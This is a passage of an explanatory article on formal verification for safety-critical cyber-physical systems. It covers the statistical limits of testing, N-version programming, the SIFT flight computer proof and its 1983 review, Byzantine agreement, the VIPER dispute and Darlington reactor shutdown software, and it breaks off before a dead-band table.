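# Formal methods for safety in cyber-physical systems: history and current limits

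## What formal methods are and why testing is not enough

Formal methods are mathematical techniques for specifying computer systems and for proving that a model of a system, or its code, has a stated property. Engineers have used them since the 1970s on computers whose errors can kill people, including flight computers, reactor shutdown systems, railway signalling and, more recently, controllers that contain neural networks. A proof can cover every input a program might receive, while each test covers only one.

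All of these are cyber-physical systems, in which computers sense and control physical processes. A reactor trip system is among the simplest. In a hypothetical reactor, a computer reads three coolant pressure sensors ten times a second. If at least two readings exceed 165 bar, it trips the reactor by releasing the control rods, which fall into the core and stop the chain reaction. The computer also sets a latch, a stored yes-or-no value that stays set until an operator clears it. While the latch is set, the motor that raises the rods must have no power.

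A specification is a precise statement of what a system must or must not do. "The reactor shall trip on high pressure" is not precise enough, because it does not specify how high the pressure must be, how many sensors must detect it, or how soon the reactor must trip. Writing the requirement in logic forces the writer to address such questions, though it does not guarantee good answers. Rushby (1993), in *Formal Methods and the Certification of Critical Systems*, a report for American aviation regulators, recalls that early formal specifications of sorting required the output to be in order but omitted the requirement that it contain the same items as the input. A program that always returns 1, 2, 3, whatever its input, would satisfy them.

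A proof applies to a model, which is a mathematical description of the system or its surroundings. For the trip system, the model might include the three readings, the latch and the motor's power, with rules for how each can change. It also needs assumptions about the plant, such as how fast the pressure can rise and how sensors fail. A model that combines discrete computer steps with continuous physical motion is called a hybrid system.

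The word "proof" suggests complete certainty, and Rushby advises readers to substitute "logical calculation". Much of this calculation relies on invariants, conditions that hold at the start and that every step preserves, so they always hold. One example is "the motor has no power while the latch is set". Suppose each step of the program does one of four things. It sets the latch and cuts the motor's power, powers the motor while the latch is clear, clears the latch at the operator's command, or leaves both alone. The condition holds at start-up because the motor has no power. If it holds before a step, checking the four cases shows that it also holds afterwards. Together, these two arguments cover runs of any length and any sequence of steps. The statement each one proves is called a proof obligation, because it must be proved to establish the overall claim.

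### Kinds of property

Invariants are one of several kinds of property that engineers prove. The trip system can supply an example of each.

| Kind of property | Example for the trip system | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant | The rod motor never has power while the latch is set | One moment at which it does |
| Eventual response | If two sensors stay above the limit, the rods eventually fall | An endless run in which the rods stay up |
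| Absence of run-time errors | The program never divides by zero or overflows a number | One input that triggers such an error |
| Agreement of code with specification | For every set of readings, the code orders a trip exactly when the specification requires one | One set of readings on which they differ |
| Deadline | The release order goes out within 0.2 seconds of the second high reading | One run in which it comes later |
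| Bound on a probability | If sensors fail independently, each with probability at most 10⁻⁴ per demand, two or more fail together with probability at most 3 × 10⁻⁸ | A higher probability calculated from the same model |

The invariant and the deadline are safety properties, which means they claim that something bad never happens, and a finite run can refute them. The eventual response cannot be refuted this way, because the rods might still fall after any wait, however long. This makes it a weak guarantee for a reactor, and a deadline is usually more useful to prove. Safety also does not always require full correctness. Rushby points out that the critical question about a component is often whether it can malfunction in one particular way, and a proof can target that malfunction alone.

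### Three families of tools

A theorem prover is a program that checks, and partly finds, proofs in a formal logic, usually with human guidance. The user writes the model as axioms and the property as a theorem, then leads the tool through intermediate results. The prover accepts a step only if it matches one of a small set of inference rules; HOL, an early and influential prover, has seven primitive rules. Most of the tool's complexity is in searching for steps to try. A bug in the search usually makes the prover miss a proof, while the much smaller part that applies the rules guards against false proofs. Because the prover works with general statements, it can handle systems with infinitely many states. Proofs require skilled labour, above all to find the right invariant, because many true properties are too weak to prove step by step until someone strengthens them.

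Model checking automatically explores all reachable states of a model to prove a property or find a counterexample. The tool starts from the initial states, adds every state that one step can reach, and repeats until nothing new appears. If it finds a bad state, the path to that state shows how the failure can occur. To check that a response eventually comes, the tool looks for a loop in which it never does. If each of the trip system's three sensors is reduced to "high", "normal" or "dead", and the latch and the motor are each on or off, the system has at most 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 108 states. The number of possible states grows rapidly as variables are added, and forty independent on-off variables give about a trillion combinations. Efficient encodings make much larger models tractable, but engineers often have to simplify the model first, and the result then covers only what the simplification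 preserved.

Abstract interpretation is automatic analysis that computes an over-approximation of everything a program can do. The tool runs the code on descriptions of sets of numbers, such as intervals, rather than on particular numbers. Suppose the trip computer also shows operators the average of its working sensors, dividing the sum of the readings by the number of sensors that respond. That number lies between 0 and 3, and because the interval contains zero, the tool reports a possible division by zero. If the programmer adds a check that at least one sensor responds, the interval shrinks to 1 to 3 and the warning disappears. Intervals are imprecise, so the tool can also raise false alarms. If two quantities each range from 0 to 3 but always differ by one, an interval analysis computes their difference as anything from −3 to 3 and warns about a zero that can never occur. Engineers lose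 time to such false alarms, but the method can analyse code directly, with little human guidance.

A method is sound if it never declares a property proved when it is false in the model. Testing a sample of inputs is unsound in this sense, because a system can pass a thousand tests and fail the next. A sound method can still fail to prove a true property. An abstract interpreter may raise a false alarm, a model checker may run out of memory, and a theorem prover may stall until its user supplies a missing lemma. Some of these failures are unavoidable, because no algorithm can correctly decide every such question about every program. Soundness also applies only to the model, so if the model assumes that a reactor's sensors never fail, a sound tool may prove the reactor safe even though a sensor failure could make it unsafe.

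### One failure in a billion hours

Engineers in other fields also rely on tests, with good reason, because a beam that carries ten tonnes will carry nine. Rushby argues that software lacks this continuity because its behaviour comes from a succession of discrete choices, so a program that is right at 164 and 166 bar may be wrong at 165. Tested cases are therefore weaker evidence about untested ones. Aviation also had a requirement that testing could not realistically verify, even under generous statistical assumptions.

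In 1988 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) advised that failures which would prevent continued safe flight and landing should be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the operational life of an aircraft type, and it gave a probability on the order of 10⁻⁹ per flight-hour as a guide. Rushby retraces the arithmetic behind this figure. A hundred aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years accumulate about 10⁷ hours. If each aircraft has ten critical systems, and each system has ten ways to fail catastrophically, each of those hundred failures is allowed a probability of about 10⁻⁹ per hour. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) has replaced the 1988 circular and still relates the severity of a failure to its probability. The International Federation of Airworthiness describes the European regulator's plans to apply the same figure to electric air taxis that carry passengers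 over cities.

The figure applies to whole systems, and aviation rules assign no failure rate to the software inside them. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, thought this exemption unreasonable where regulators otherwise quantify risk. Software does not wear out, but a failure rate is still meaningful for it because inputs arrive more or less at random and some trigger design faults.

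Two NASA researchers did the arithmetic. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, took a required failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight. If failures arrive at a constant rate, the mean time to failure μ follows from

μ = 10 hours / −ln(1 − 10⁻⁹) ≈ 10¹⁰ hours.

If n copies are tested at once and any that fail are replaced, the expected wait for r failures is μ × r / n, where μ is the mean time to failure of one copy. The first failure would take about 1.14 million years to appear with one copy, 114,000 years with ten, and 114 years with ten thousand. A single failure gives the weakest statistics, so a convincing test would take longer. These figures assume a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over ten hours, which is ten times stricter than the FAA's requirement of 10⁻⁹ per hour. Relaxing the requirement to the FAA's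 level helps little, since Rushby estimates that one system would still need 114,000 years of failure-free testing.

Simulation has reduced part of this obstacle. Ten thousand simulators, each running a hundred times faster than real time, would cut the million years to about one. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011), a retrospective after two decades, agreed that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible. However, the apparatus that runs the tests and judges the answers may not be trustworthy. The simulated inputs must also match what aircraft meet in flight, including rare combinations of failed parts, and at one failure in a billion hours a small mismatch can invalidate the result.

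### Debugging trends and independent versions

Engineers proposed two shortcuts around the waiting time. One, the reliability growth model, fits a curve to the failure rates seen as programmers remove bugs, then extrapolates to the finished program. Butler and Finelli tried this on published data for a program whose failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.00077 over six recorded stages of bug removal. A flight computer that handles ten inputs a second would need a failure probability of 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. The fitted curve reaches that level after 23 removals, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years of testing. Across the six programs in the data set, the estimates ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

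Testing reveals frequent faults early, so the ones that remain are rare, and removing one improves the program only a little. In failure data from a command and control system, Littlewood and Strigini found that after 40 failures the total test time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. Each repair can also introduce a new fault, a possibility that most reliability growth models leave out.

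The other shortcut, N-version programming, is borrowed from hardware. Several teams write the same program separately, the versions run side by side, and a vote decides the output. Suppose each of three versions fails on one execution in a million. If the failures are independent, at least two fail together with probability close to 3 × (10⁻⁶)² = 3 × 10⁻¹². At one execution a second, this gives about 10⁻⁸ per hour, a figure calculated entirely from rates that a laboratory can measure. Butler and Finelli note that without independence, the probability of the versions failing together could be anywhere from zero to about one in a hundred per hour.

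In 1986, Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment and was then run on a million more. Six programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that if failures had been independent at the observed rates, two or more programs would have failed together on about 127 inputs. They actually failed together on 1,255, and on two of those inputs eight programs failed at once.

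The shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but goes wrong at limited precision. Others overlooked one of the two arrangements in which three points lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone. They did not blame the specification, which had been debugged in an earlier experiment. They cautioned that their result concerned one problem and programs of at most about a thousand lines, and that it did not show voting to be useless.

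*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the exercise with AI coding agents. It gave the same specification to 69 combinations of agent software, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the entry test. These programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if their failures were independent. Many had computed the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle enclosing them, an error that appeared across vendors and languages. Voting still reduced average failures per million inputs from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. This somewhat overstates the benefit of voting, since one program with 10,469 failures accounts for more than half of all the single-program failures. More importantly, a million inputs can support claims of around one failure in a million, and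 the flight computer needs a rate several hundred million times lower.

A larger experiment of this kind would not close the gap. Two particular versions cannot fail together more often than the whole voted system fails, so in a system reliable enough for aviation, their joint failures must be too rare to observe. Butler and Finelli give an example in which each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If the versions failed independently, the rate of joint failure would be about 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. If the true rate were 10⁻⁷, a thousand times higher, a century of testing would most likely reveal no joint failures. Experiments can therefore refute independence in programs of ordinary quality, but they cannot confirm it in programs reliable enough for aviation.

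### What a proof offers instead

Proof avoids the long wait that testing requires. The inductive argument about the latch and the motor takes a few lines and covers a billion hours of operation as well as one. This attracted the builders of flight computers, beginning in the 1970s with a machine called SIFT.

The result is a conditional theorem rather than a failure rate. Rushby writes its general form as assumptions ⊃ (design ⊃ requirements), where ⊃ means "implies". If the surroundings behave as assumed, a system built to this design meets these requirements. For the trip system, one assumption might be that at most one sensor fails at a time. If two freeze at a normal reading while the pressure climbs, the theorem remains true but the rods do not drop. A requirement can also be wrong, for instance if the limit should have been 160 bar. Stating the assumptions at least lets engineers examine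 them and, where possible, measure them.

A proof can still bear on probability by another route. Bertolino and Strigini (1998), in *Assessing the risk due to software faults*, separate the chance that a program fails on a given run from the chance that it contains no relevant fault at all, which they call the probability of perfection. The probability of surviving any number of runs is at least the probability of perfection, because a perfect program never fails. Their examples show when this matters:

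- A reactor protection system that must act twice a year faces 60 demands in 30 years. A failure probability of one in a thousand per demand already gives a 94% chance of no failure, and a few thousand realistic tests can support such a claim.
- A fleet of 400 airliners makes 3.6 million flights in 30 years. Even one failure in ten million flights leaves a 30% chance of at least one failure. Being 90% sure that the software has no dangerous fault would bring the chance below 10%.

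So proof adds most where demands are frequent and the system must last, provided someone can justify the 90% confidence. Bertolino and Strigini find such confidence plausible for a very simple and heavily checked program, such as one that compares a sensor reading with a threshold, or for a proof that excludes one specific kind of failure. In other cases, the number would have to come from data on how often earlier proofs of the same kind missed a defect. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was collecting those data.

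## The first attempt to prove a flight computer correct, 1973 to 1993

In the 1970s NASA was studying airliners that would save fuel by giving up some natural stability. A crew could not fly such an aircraft by hand if its flight computer failed, so the computer needed the one-in-a-billion reliability that testing cannot demonstrate. NASA's Langley Research Center had sponsored work on fault-tolerant computers since 1972, and the Californian research institute SRI designed one for Langley called SIFT (Software Implemented Fault Tolerance). Wensley, Lamport and colleagues wrote in *SIFT* (1978) that the need for a mathematical proof of reliability had been a major influence on the design. The Bendix Corporation built the machine. According to Goodloe's *Formal Methods Applied to Safety-Critical Systems*, it reached Langley in 1981 with six processors, and a second contract paid SRI to prove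 its operating system correct.

### Replication and voting

SIFT runs each critical task on three or five processors. Each processor broadcasts its result to all the others, and software on every processor takes the majority value, so a single wrong result is outvoted. *Design Verification of SIFT* (Moser, Melliar-Smith and Schwartz, 1987) explains that each sender has its own region of every receiver's memory. A faulty processor can fill its own region with garbage but cannot overwrite what the others sent.

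Voting alone could not meet NASA's target, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ on a ten-hour flight. Wensley and colleagues estimated that a processor would fail about once in 10,000 hours, or with probability 10⁻³ during the flight. If three processors vote and nothing replaces a failed one, the probability that two fail during the flight is about 3 × (10⁻³)² = 3 × 10⁻⁶. SIFT therefore reconfigures itself. A task called the global executive collects reports of disagreements, identifies the faulty processor and moves its work elsewhere. With five processors, the probability that one fails during the flight is about 5 × 10⁻³. If moving its work takes one second, the probability that one of the remaining four fails within that second is 4 × 10⁻⁴ / 3,600, or about 1.1 × 10⁻⁷. The product is roughly 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, just under the target. The units that Bendix delivered failed more than once every 2,000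 hours, and at that rate SIFT would have to reconfigure within about 0.07 seconds to meet the target.

This arithmetic holds only if processors fail independently and the software managing them is correct. An error in the voting or reconfiguration software would affect every processor at once, and SRI set out to verify this software.

Voting on exact values also requires working processors to compute from the same inputs at nearly the same time. Some designers tried to avoid this requirement by letting each computer run on its own clock and averaging or selecting among the outputs. *Formal Verification of Algorithms for Critical Systems* (Rushby and von Henke, 1993) gives the example of the AFTI-F16, an experimental fighter with three such computers. The computers sampled noisy sensors at slightly different moments, which on flight 44 led them to take different branches of the control program.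 No hardware had broken, but each computer flagged the other two as failed, and the pilot flew home on a single digital channel.

### Why three computers are not enough

Before 1980, engineers generally assumed that a system of three processors could tolerate a fault in one of them. *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, by Pease, Shostak and Lamport, showed that it cannot if the faulty processor can send different information to different recipients.

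Suppose computer A reads an airspeed sensor and sends the value to B and C, which then exchange the values they received. If A works, every other working computer must end up with A's reading. If A is faulty, B and C must still end up with the same value, because otherwise they will compute different results from then on.

| Situation | Messages B has | Messages C has |
|---|---|---|
| A works and reads 200 knots; C is faulty | 200 from A, "A sent 240" from C | (C is faulty) |
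| A works and reads 240 knots; B is faulty | (B is faulty) | 240 from A, "A sent 200" from B |
| A is faulty and sends 200 to B but 240 to C | 200 from A, "A sent 240" from C | 240 from A, "A sent 200" from B |

When C is the faulty computer, B must settle on 200. B receives exactly the same messages when A is faulty, so it settles on 200 then too. By the same reasoning, C settles on 240, and two working computers disagree. Further rounds of messages do not help, because the faulty computer can keep sending messages consistent with the false account.

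A fourth computer, D, removes the ambiguity. A sends its reading to B, C and D, each of them relays the value it received to the other two, and each takes the majority of the three values it then has. If A works and C is faulty, B has 200 from A, 200 from D and an arbitrary value from C, so it uses 200, and D does the same. If A is faulty and sends 200, 240 and 200, the other three work, so they all have the same three values and agree on 200. If A sends three different values, there is no majority, and they all use a default fixed in advance.

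In general, tolerating m faulty computers takes at least 3m + 1 computers. If 3m were enough, a system made of three blocks of m computers would survive the failure of any one block. Three computers, each simulating a block, could then agree despite one failure, which the argument above rules out. Pease and colleagues also showed that 2m + 1 are enough with digital signatures, which stop a computer from altering the values it relays.

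Clocks have the same problem. Usually, each of three computers set its clock to the middle of the three readings. Wensley and colleagues describe a case in which A's clock is slightly ahead of B's, and C's faulty clock appears to be ahead of A's when A reads it but behind B's when B reads it. A and B each find that their own reading is the middle one, so neither adjusts its clock, and the two drift apart until the system fails. Even a clock that fails randomly can cause this, because two computers that read it at slightly different times may get different readings.

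In 1982 Lamport, Shostak and Pease, in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, recast the computers as generals besieging a city, some of them traitors, and faults of this kind have been called Byzantine ever since. They chose a story because Lamport had noticed how much attention the tale of the dining philosophers had brought to another computing puzzle. Daniels (2022), in *What do Byzantine Generals and Airbus Airliners Have in Common?*, attributes a 2020 incident at Taipei to the same problem. All three primary flight-control computers on an Airbus A330 shut down during landing, and the aircraft stopped ten metres from the end of the runway.

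### From the requirement down to the code

Moser and colleagues wanted SRI's proof to start from a top-level statement short enough for people to check by reading it, and to continue through a chain of more detailed descriptions down to the code. They rejected writing a specification close to the program and proving that the two matched, because such a specification is as long as the program and just as likely to be wrong.

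| Level | What it describes |
|---|---|
| Input/output | While the system is safe, each task's result is its intended function applied to the results of its input tasks. No processors appear. There are eight axioms. |
| Replication | Several processors run each task and vote on the results, as if they formed one machine with one time. |
| Activity | Each processor has its own clock, its own schedule and only local information, and broadcasts its results. |
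| PrePost | What must hold before and after each Pascal procedure on a single processor. |
| Pascal program | The text that a compiler turns into machine instructions. |

In this method, called refinement, each more detailed version is proved to respect the previous one. For each pair of neighbouring levels, SRI wrote a mapping that defines the terms of the upper level using those of the lower. The replication level, for example, uses the term "safe" for some processors. The mapping to the activity level defines these as processors that work, whose clocks are close enough to the others, and whose record of the current configuration matches the one agreed by the global executive. The prover then had to derive every axiom of the upper level from the axioms of the lower one. Once this has been done for every pair, anything provable at the top level is also provable at the bottom.

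The hardest link to prove was between activity and replication, because the proof had to show that separate machines on slightly different clocks behave like one synchronized machine. SIFT's design made this easier by restricting when processors can vote. It divides time into subframes of one or two milliseconds, and a processor may vote on a result only in a subframe after the one in which the last copy was broadcast. If the clocks stay close together, the data has always arrived by then and nothing overwrites it during the vote. The proof can therefore treat each step as uninterrupted and use ordinary methods for sequential programs.

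The word "safe" connected this chain to the failure rate. The proofs were to show that a safe system gives correct outputs. A separate probability model, with states for the numbers of working and faulty processors, was used to calculate how likely the system was to remain safe for ten hours.

The chain was incomplete when outside researchers examined it in 1983. SRI's prover had checked that a safe system runs its scheduled tasks, gives them correct inputs and masks processor faults in their results. NASA's *Peer Review of a Formal Verification/Design Proof Methodology* (1985) records what lay outside that result:

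- SRI had not verified the code for clock synchronization, agreement on sensor values or reconfiguration.
- The proof assumed that the Pascal compiler and the Bendix processor were correct, and that every task finished in its allotted time.
- Nobody had proved that the probability model matched the system, so the proof gave no failure rate.
- The verified Pascal was a cleaned-up version. The delivered program contained assembly code and special hardware operations that SRI had not formalized.

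An attempt to verify part of the system's machine code failed, partly because the formal definition of the processor filled the theorem prover's memory.

By 1987 SRI had filled some of these gaps. Moser and colleagues report proofs that the design satisfies the probability model's assumptions about how the system moves between states, though engineers still estimated the rates of those moves by hand. A timing analysis showed that the main program finished before its next interrupt. SRI still assumed that the compiler and the processor were correct. Moser and colleagues conclude that proofs of this size were possible only as a "tour de force". Changing a specification and rerunning its proofs often took close to an hour.

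Moser and colleagues report that the work found four design faults, and they describe two of them. Writing the specifications exposed the problem with three clocks. The proof then showed that a task not scheduled to run did not refresh its default result, so errors from temporary disturbances could accumulate there unnoticed. SRI told NASA's reviewers that, even knowing the faults, it could not think of a test that would have been expected to reveal them.

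### The Atlanta review

The review took place over two days in July 1983 at the Georgia Institute of Technology in Atlanta. NASA invited about twenty researchers, both advocates of verification and sceptics. The host, Richard De Millo, and another panel member, Richard Lipton, had published a well-known attack on program verification four years earlier.

The panel warned that "one does not prove correctness of a system; one proves properties of abstractions". Verification therefore could not guarantee a failure probability of 10⁻⁹, and the hardest part was finding all the right properties to verify. SRI agreed that even a finished verification could not prove SIFT reliable.

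The specifications drew more damaging criticism. They were meant to be readable, yet the panel of experts needed a day and a half to understand the top level. The panel also found that three sets of axioms for ordinary mathematical notions, such as choosing an element from a set, were inconsistent or did not mean what SRI had intended. Inconsistent axioms imply every statement, so a prover can derive a false theorem from them even when it works correctly. One panellist thought the three errors unimportant in an experimental system. Others took them as a sign that larger systems would have similar errors.

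SRI found another gap after the meeting, when a colleague worked out the mathematical basis of the method in response to the panel's questions. The top-level specification put no limits on the schedule, so it implied that SIFT could run all its tasks at the same time. SRI conceded that the proof was incomplete in a way it had not noticed, but believed the proofs it had completed were correct.

The panel's sharpest criticism was of SRI's publicity. SRI's researchers had written in a 1982 article that the proof was complete from the most abstract specification to the Pascal program, apart from reconfiguration. Several panel members had believed this, and the panel called SRI's claims strongly misleading, mostly because of what the claims omitted. The panel took so long to establish what SRI had done that it never properly discussed its general question, the role of formal methods in validating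 a system.

Some panellists also asked whether verification had made the design worse. Between 1978 and 1983, fixed tables had replaced flexible scheduling in SIFT. Application programmers now had to prepare a schedule for every possible combination of working and faulty processors, which created new opportunities for mistakes. The panel suspected that the change had been made to accommodate the proof. Other panellists defended the effort, and one saw no real alternative to formal verification at this level of reliability.

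Ricky Butler monitored the SIFT contract for NASA and later calculated with George Finelli how long reliability tests would take. In *Formal Methods at NASA Langley* (2002), Butler judges the project a failure because it did not meet its primary objective, a verified operating system. He adds that it produced important results, including Byzantine agreement and fault-tolerant clock synchronization. SRI International (2025) describes Byzantine agreement as a later basis of blockchain.

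### Checking a published proof by machine

In 1985 Leslie Lamport and Michael Melliar-Smith, who had both worked on SIFT, published a detailed pencil-and-paper proof that one of SIFT's clock algorithms keeps clocks synchronized despite Byzantine faults. Three years later John Rushby and Friedrich von Henke began checking the proof with EHDM, SRI's theorem prover at the time, because they wanted to build hardware for the algorithm and could not convince themselves of every detail.

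Each computer periodically reads how far every other clock is from its own. It replaces any difference larger than a limit Δ with zero, averages all the differences and corrects its clock by the result. Let n be the number of clocks, m the number that are faulty, ε the largest error in reading a working clock, and δ the greatest permitted gap between two working clocks. Two working computers form estimates of a third working clock that differ by at most 2ε. Their estimates of a faulty clock can differ by as much as 2Δ + δ. Averaged over all n clocks, the difference is at most

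[(n − m) × 2ε + m × (2Δ + δ)] / n,

and this must not exceed δ. Rearranging gives

δ ≥ 2ε + 2mΔ / (n − m).

The limit Δ must also be at least δ + ε, or the computers would discard readings from good clocks. Together, the two conditions give n > 3m, the same bound as for sensor values. With one faulty clock out of four, δ must be at least 8ε, so computers that read each other's clocks to within 5 microseconds can stay within 40 microseconds of each other. This sketch ignores drift between corrections and the fact that computers do not act at the same instant, and such details caused most of the difficulty and most of the errors.

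Rushby and von Henke (1989), in *Formal Verification of a Fault Tolerant Clock Synchronization Algorithm*, found that four of the five supporting lemmas in the published proof were false or otherwise flawed, as was the main induction. The induction was supposed to show that if the gap between clocks is less than δ in one period, it is less than δ in the next. It showed only that the gap would be *approximately* less than δ, and small excesses could add up from period to period. The algorithm could still be proved correct, but some of its assumptions and the constraints on its parameters had to change, and engineers need these to build the hardware. The first version of the machine-checked proof took one person a little over a month, and the version described in 1993 contained just under 200 proofs.

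Work of this kind continued at Langley. *Formal Verification for Fault-Tolerant Architectures* (Owre, Rushby and colleagues, 1993) describes the reliable computing platform, a successor to SIFT. It reports that people other than the original author often had to understand and modify a finished proof, so the researchers improved their tools in response. Goodloe traces a line from SIFT through EHDM to PVS, the prover that NASA has since used on many aerospace problems.

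### Do proofs need readers?

In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), De Millo, Lipton and Alan Perlis had argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem as colleagues read its proof, teach it, simplify it and use the result elsewhere, not simply because someone has written down a proof. Many published proofs fail during this process. They argued that proofs about programs would never go through it because they are long and dull and nobody would want to read them, so a machine's announcement that it had verified a program would deserve little confidence. They also pointed out that specifications of real systems are long and complicated, and that programs keep changing after someone has verified them.

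Edsger Dijkstra, a leading advocate of proving programs correct, dismissed an early version of the paper as "a political pamphlet from the Middle Ages". A more substantial reply is that a mechanical checker can check every step of a proof, however tedious. People then have to examine only the specification and the checker, and many proofs share the same checker.

SIFT gave both sides evidence. The clock proof had been in a leading journal for several years, and Rushby and von Henke knew of no reader who had noticed its flaws. The machine was better than human readers at checking long chains of small calculations. But the Atlanta panel had found errors in axioms that SRI's prover had accepted, and it noted that SIFT still relied on a social process to catch mistakes in the specification. Similarly, Bill Young, who repeated Rushby and von Henke's verification with a different prover, pointed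 out that no perfect clock could satisfy their original definition of a good clock. Rushby and von Henke said that they trusted the algorithm because working through the proof with the prover had made them understand it, and that their main contribution was a corrected proof for people to read. So De Millo and colleagues were wrong to expect little from mechanical checking, but their argument still applies to specifications, which a checker has to take as given.

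### What can a proof be about?

The philosopher James Fetzer raised a different objection in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988), arguing that no proof could guarantee how a program would perform when executed. A proof can establish with certainty what follows from axioms about an abstract machine, but a program running on a real computer is a physical process. Claims about its behaviour depend on evidence about that particular hardware, which can always turn out to be wrong.

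Ten computer scientists answered in a letter to the journal that had published the article, calling the article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous". Three of them, Susan Gerhart, Donald Good and von Henke, had sat on the Atlanta panel. The ten said that Fetzer had attacked a claim that researchers in the field did not make, since they knew that a proof relates a program to a specification under stated assumptions about the machine.

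Fetzer was right about the logic, and both SRI and the Atlanta panel had said much the same in 1983. But his argument does not make verification useless. Bridge builders also calculate with models, without expecting certainty about how the steel will behave. SRI's more practical answer to its reviewers was that proof and testing rest on different assumptions, so engineers can use tests to check whether the machine matches the model in the proof. Fetzer's objection has more force against public claims that omit the assumptions, as SRI's 1982 article did.

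This problem became the subject of a lawsuit over VIPER, a British microprocessor. The Royal Signals and Radar Establishment, a Ministry of Defence laboratory, designed VIPER in the 1980s for safety-critical uses and promoted it as a commercial chip with a mathematical proof that its design met its specification. The design had four levels of description, from the intended effect of each instruction down to the logic gates. At Cambridge, Avra Cohn used the HOL prover to show that the second level agreed with the first, and then completed part of the proof for the third. The laboratory checked the gates against the third level mainly by running large sets of carefully chosen cases.

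Cohn cautioned against calling the chip "verified". She argued that a proof can only relate one description to another, because neither a designer's intentions nor a piece of silicon can appear in it. NASA commissioned an independent review from Computational Logic, an American company specializing in machine-checked proof. In its 1990 report, the company concluded that nobody had formally verified VIPER to the extent its publicity suggested. Supporters of the chip replied that engineers use "proof" more broadly than logicians do, and that few processors had received such thorough scrutiny.

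Charter Technologies, which had licensed VIPER and sold few of the chips, sued the ministry in 1991 for allegedly misrepresenting what had been proved. A judge might have had to decide what counts as a mathematical proof, but Charter went out of business before the case came to trial.

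## Nuclear reactor shutdown software, 1987 to today

In the late 1980s, Canada's nuclear regulator had to decide what evidence would justify relying on software for a reactor's emergency shutdown. The Darlington station, east of Toronto, was almost ready to operate, and it was the first in Canada that used only computers to determine whether to shut a reactor down.

A shutdown system monitors measurements such as neutron levels, coolant pressure and coolant flow, and shuts down, or trips, the reactor if they reach dangerous levels. Each of Darlington's four reactors has two such systems. One drops 32 neutron-absorbing rods into the core, and the other injects a gadolinium solution, which also absorbs neutrons, into the heavy water surrounding the fuel. The two systems have separate sensors and run different programs on different makes of computer. Each system has three channels and trips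 the reactor only if at least two of them detect a dangerous condition.

Shutdown software is a good candidate for proof because its job is narrow. Roughly every 50 milliseconds, a trip computer reads its sensors, compares the readings with limits and determines whether to signal a trip. It needs little information from earlier cycles. If it detects a fault of its own, it can signal a trip, which costs money but leaves the reactor safe, whereas a flight computer has no output that is always safe.

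Other computers control the reactor during normal operation, because the Canadian industry requires safety systems to be separate from control systems. In *Software Certification Experience in the Canadian Nuclear Industry*, Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum (2011) argue that this separation was essential to any guarantee of safety at Darlington. They report pressure to relax the requirement, which they oppose because a combined system would be too complex for anyone to analyse fully.

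Each shutdown system was allowed to be unavailable for at most a thousandth of the time, or about nine hours a year. This requirement is far less demanding than aviation's one failure in a billion hours, and Bertolino and Strigini's reactor example suggests that realistic tests can support a target of this order. The regulator objected mainly that its reviewers could not tell from the documents and code whether the software did what it should.

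### The regulator's doubts

The Atomic Energy Control Board had accepted computer-based shutdown in principle in 1982, on condition that it stayed as simple as earlier designs. For *An International Survey of Industrial Applications of Formal Methods*, Craigen, Gerhart and Ralston (1993) interviewed people on both sides of the licensing process. The utility, Ontario Hydro, had hired the reactor's designer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), to develop the systems. In 1985 the board's auditors complained that coding had begun before anyone issued the specification. By March 1987 the board had found discrepancies in the documents and warned that the software might delay the licence.

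The board then hired David Parnas, a computer scientist at Queen's University in Ontario. He recommended rewriting the software according to a principle called information hiding, which keeps each decision that is likely to change within a single module. Ontario Hydro and AECL refused because their program imitated the electronic shutdown system of an older station, testing had revealed no safety problem, and a rewrite could introduce new errors. Experts in four other countries told the board that there might be a serious problem, and in late 1988 Ontario Hydro's internal review found that the software did not meet its original design standards. To break the impasse, Parnas proposed in January 1989 that they keep the code and inspect it mathematically.

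### Two sets of tables

One team wrote tables of the required behaviour, using the existing documents and expert knowledge but not the code. A second team wrote a table for each subprogram showing what the code actually did, eliminating the intermediate variables so that each output was a function of the inputs alone. A third team compared the two sets of tables and tried to prove them equivalent. Where the tables differed, Ontario Hydro's safety specialists judged whether the difference affected safety, and the programmers changed the code only if it did.

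The following example simplifies a 1989 table that Wassyng and Lawford reproduce in *Lessons Learned from a Successful Implementation of Formal Methods*. A sensor signal reaches the program as a number, and the channel must trip if the number falls below 2745. With only that limit, a signal hovering around 2745 would switch the trip on and off repeatedly, so the trip clears only when the signal rises above 2795. Engineers call the range between the two limits a dead band.

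Suppose an engineer writes: "Trip when the signal is below 2745, and clear the trip when it is above 2795." As a table, this has two rows. A proper table must pass two checks, where c₁ to cₙ are the conditions in its rows:

- **Completeness:** c₁ ∨ c₂ ∨ … ∨ cₙ is always true, so every input matches at least one row.
- **Disjointness:** cᵢ ∧ cⱼ is always false for two different rows, so no input matches more than one.

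The two-row table is incomplete because a signal of 2770 matches neither row. The English sentence sounds correct, but programmers could fill this gap in different ways. The corrected table below also shows what a hypothetical faulty program would do if it compared the signal only with 2745.

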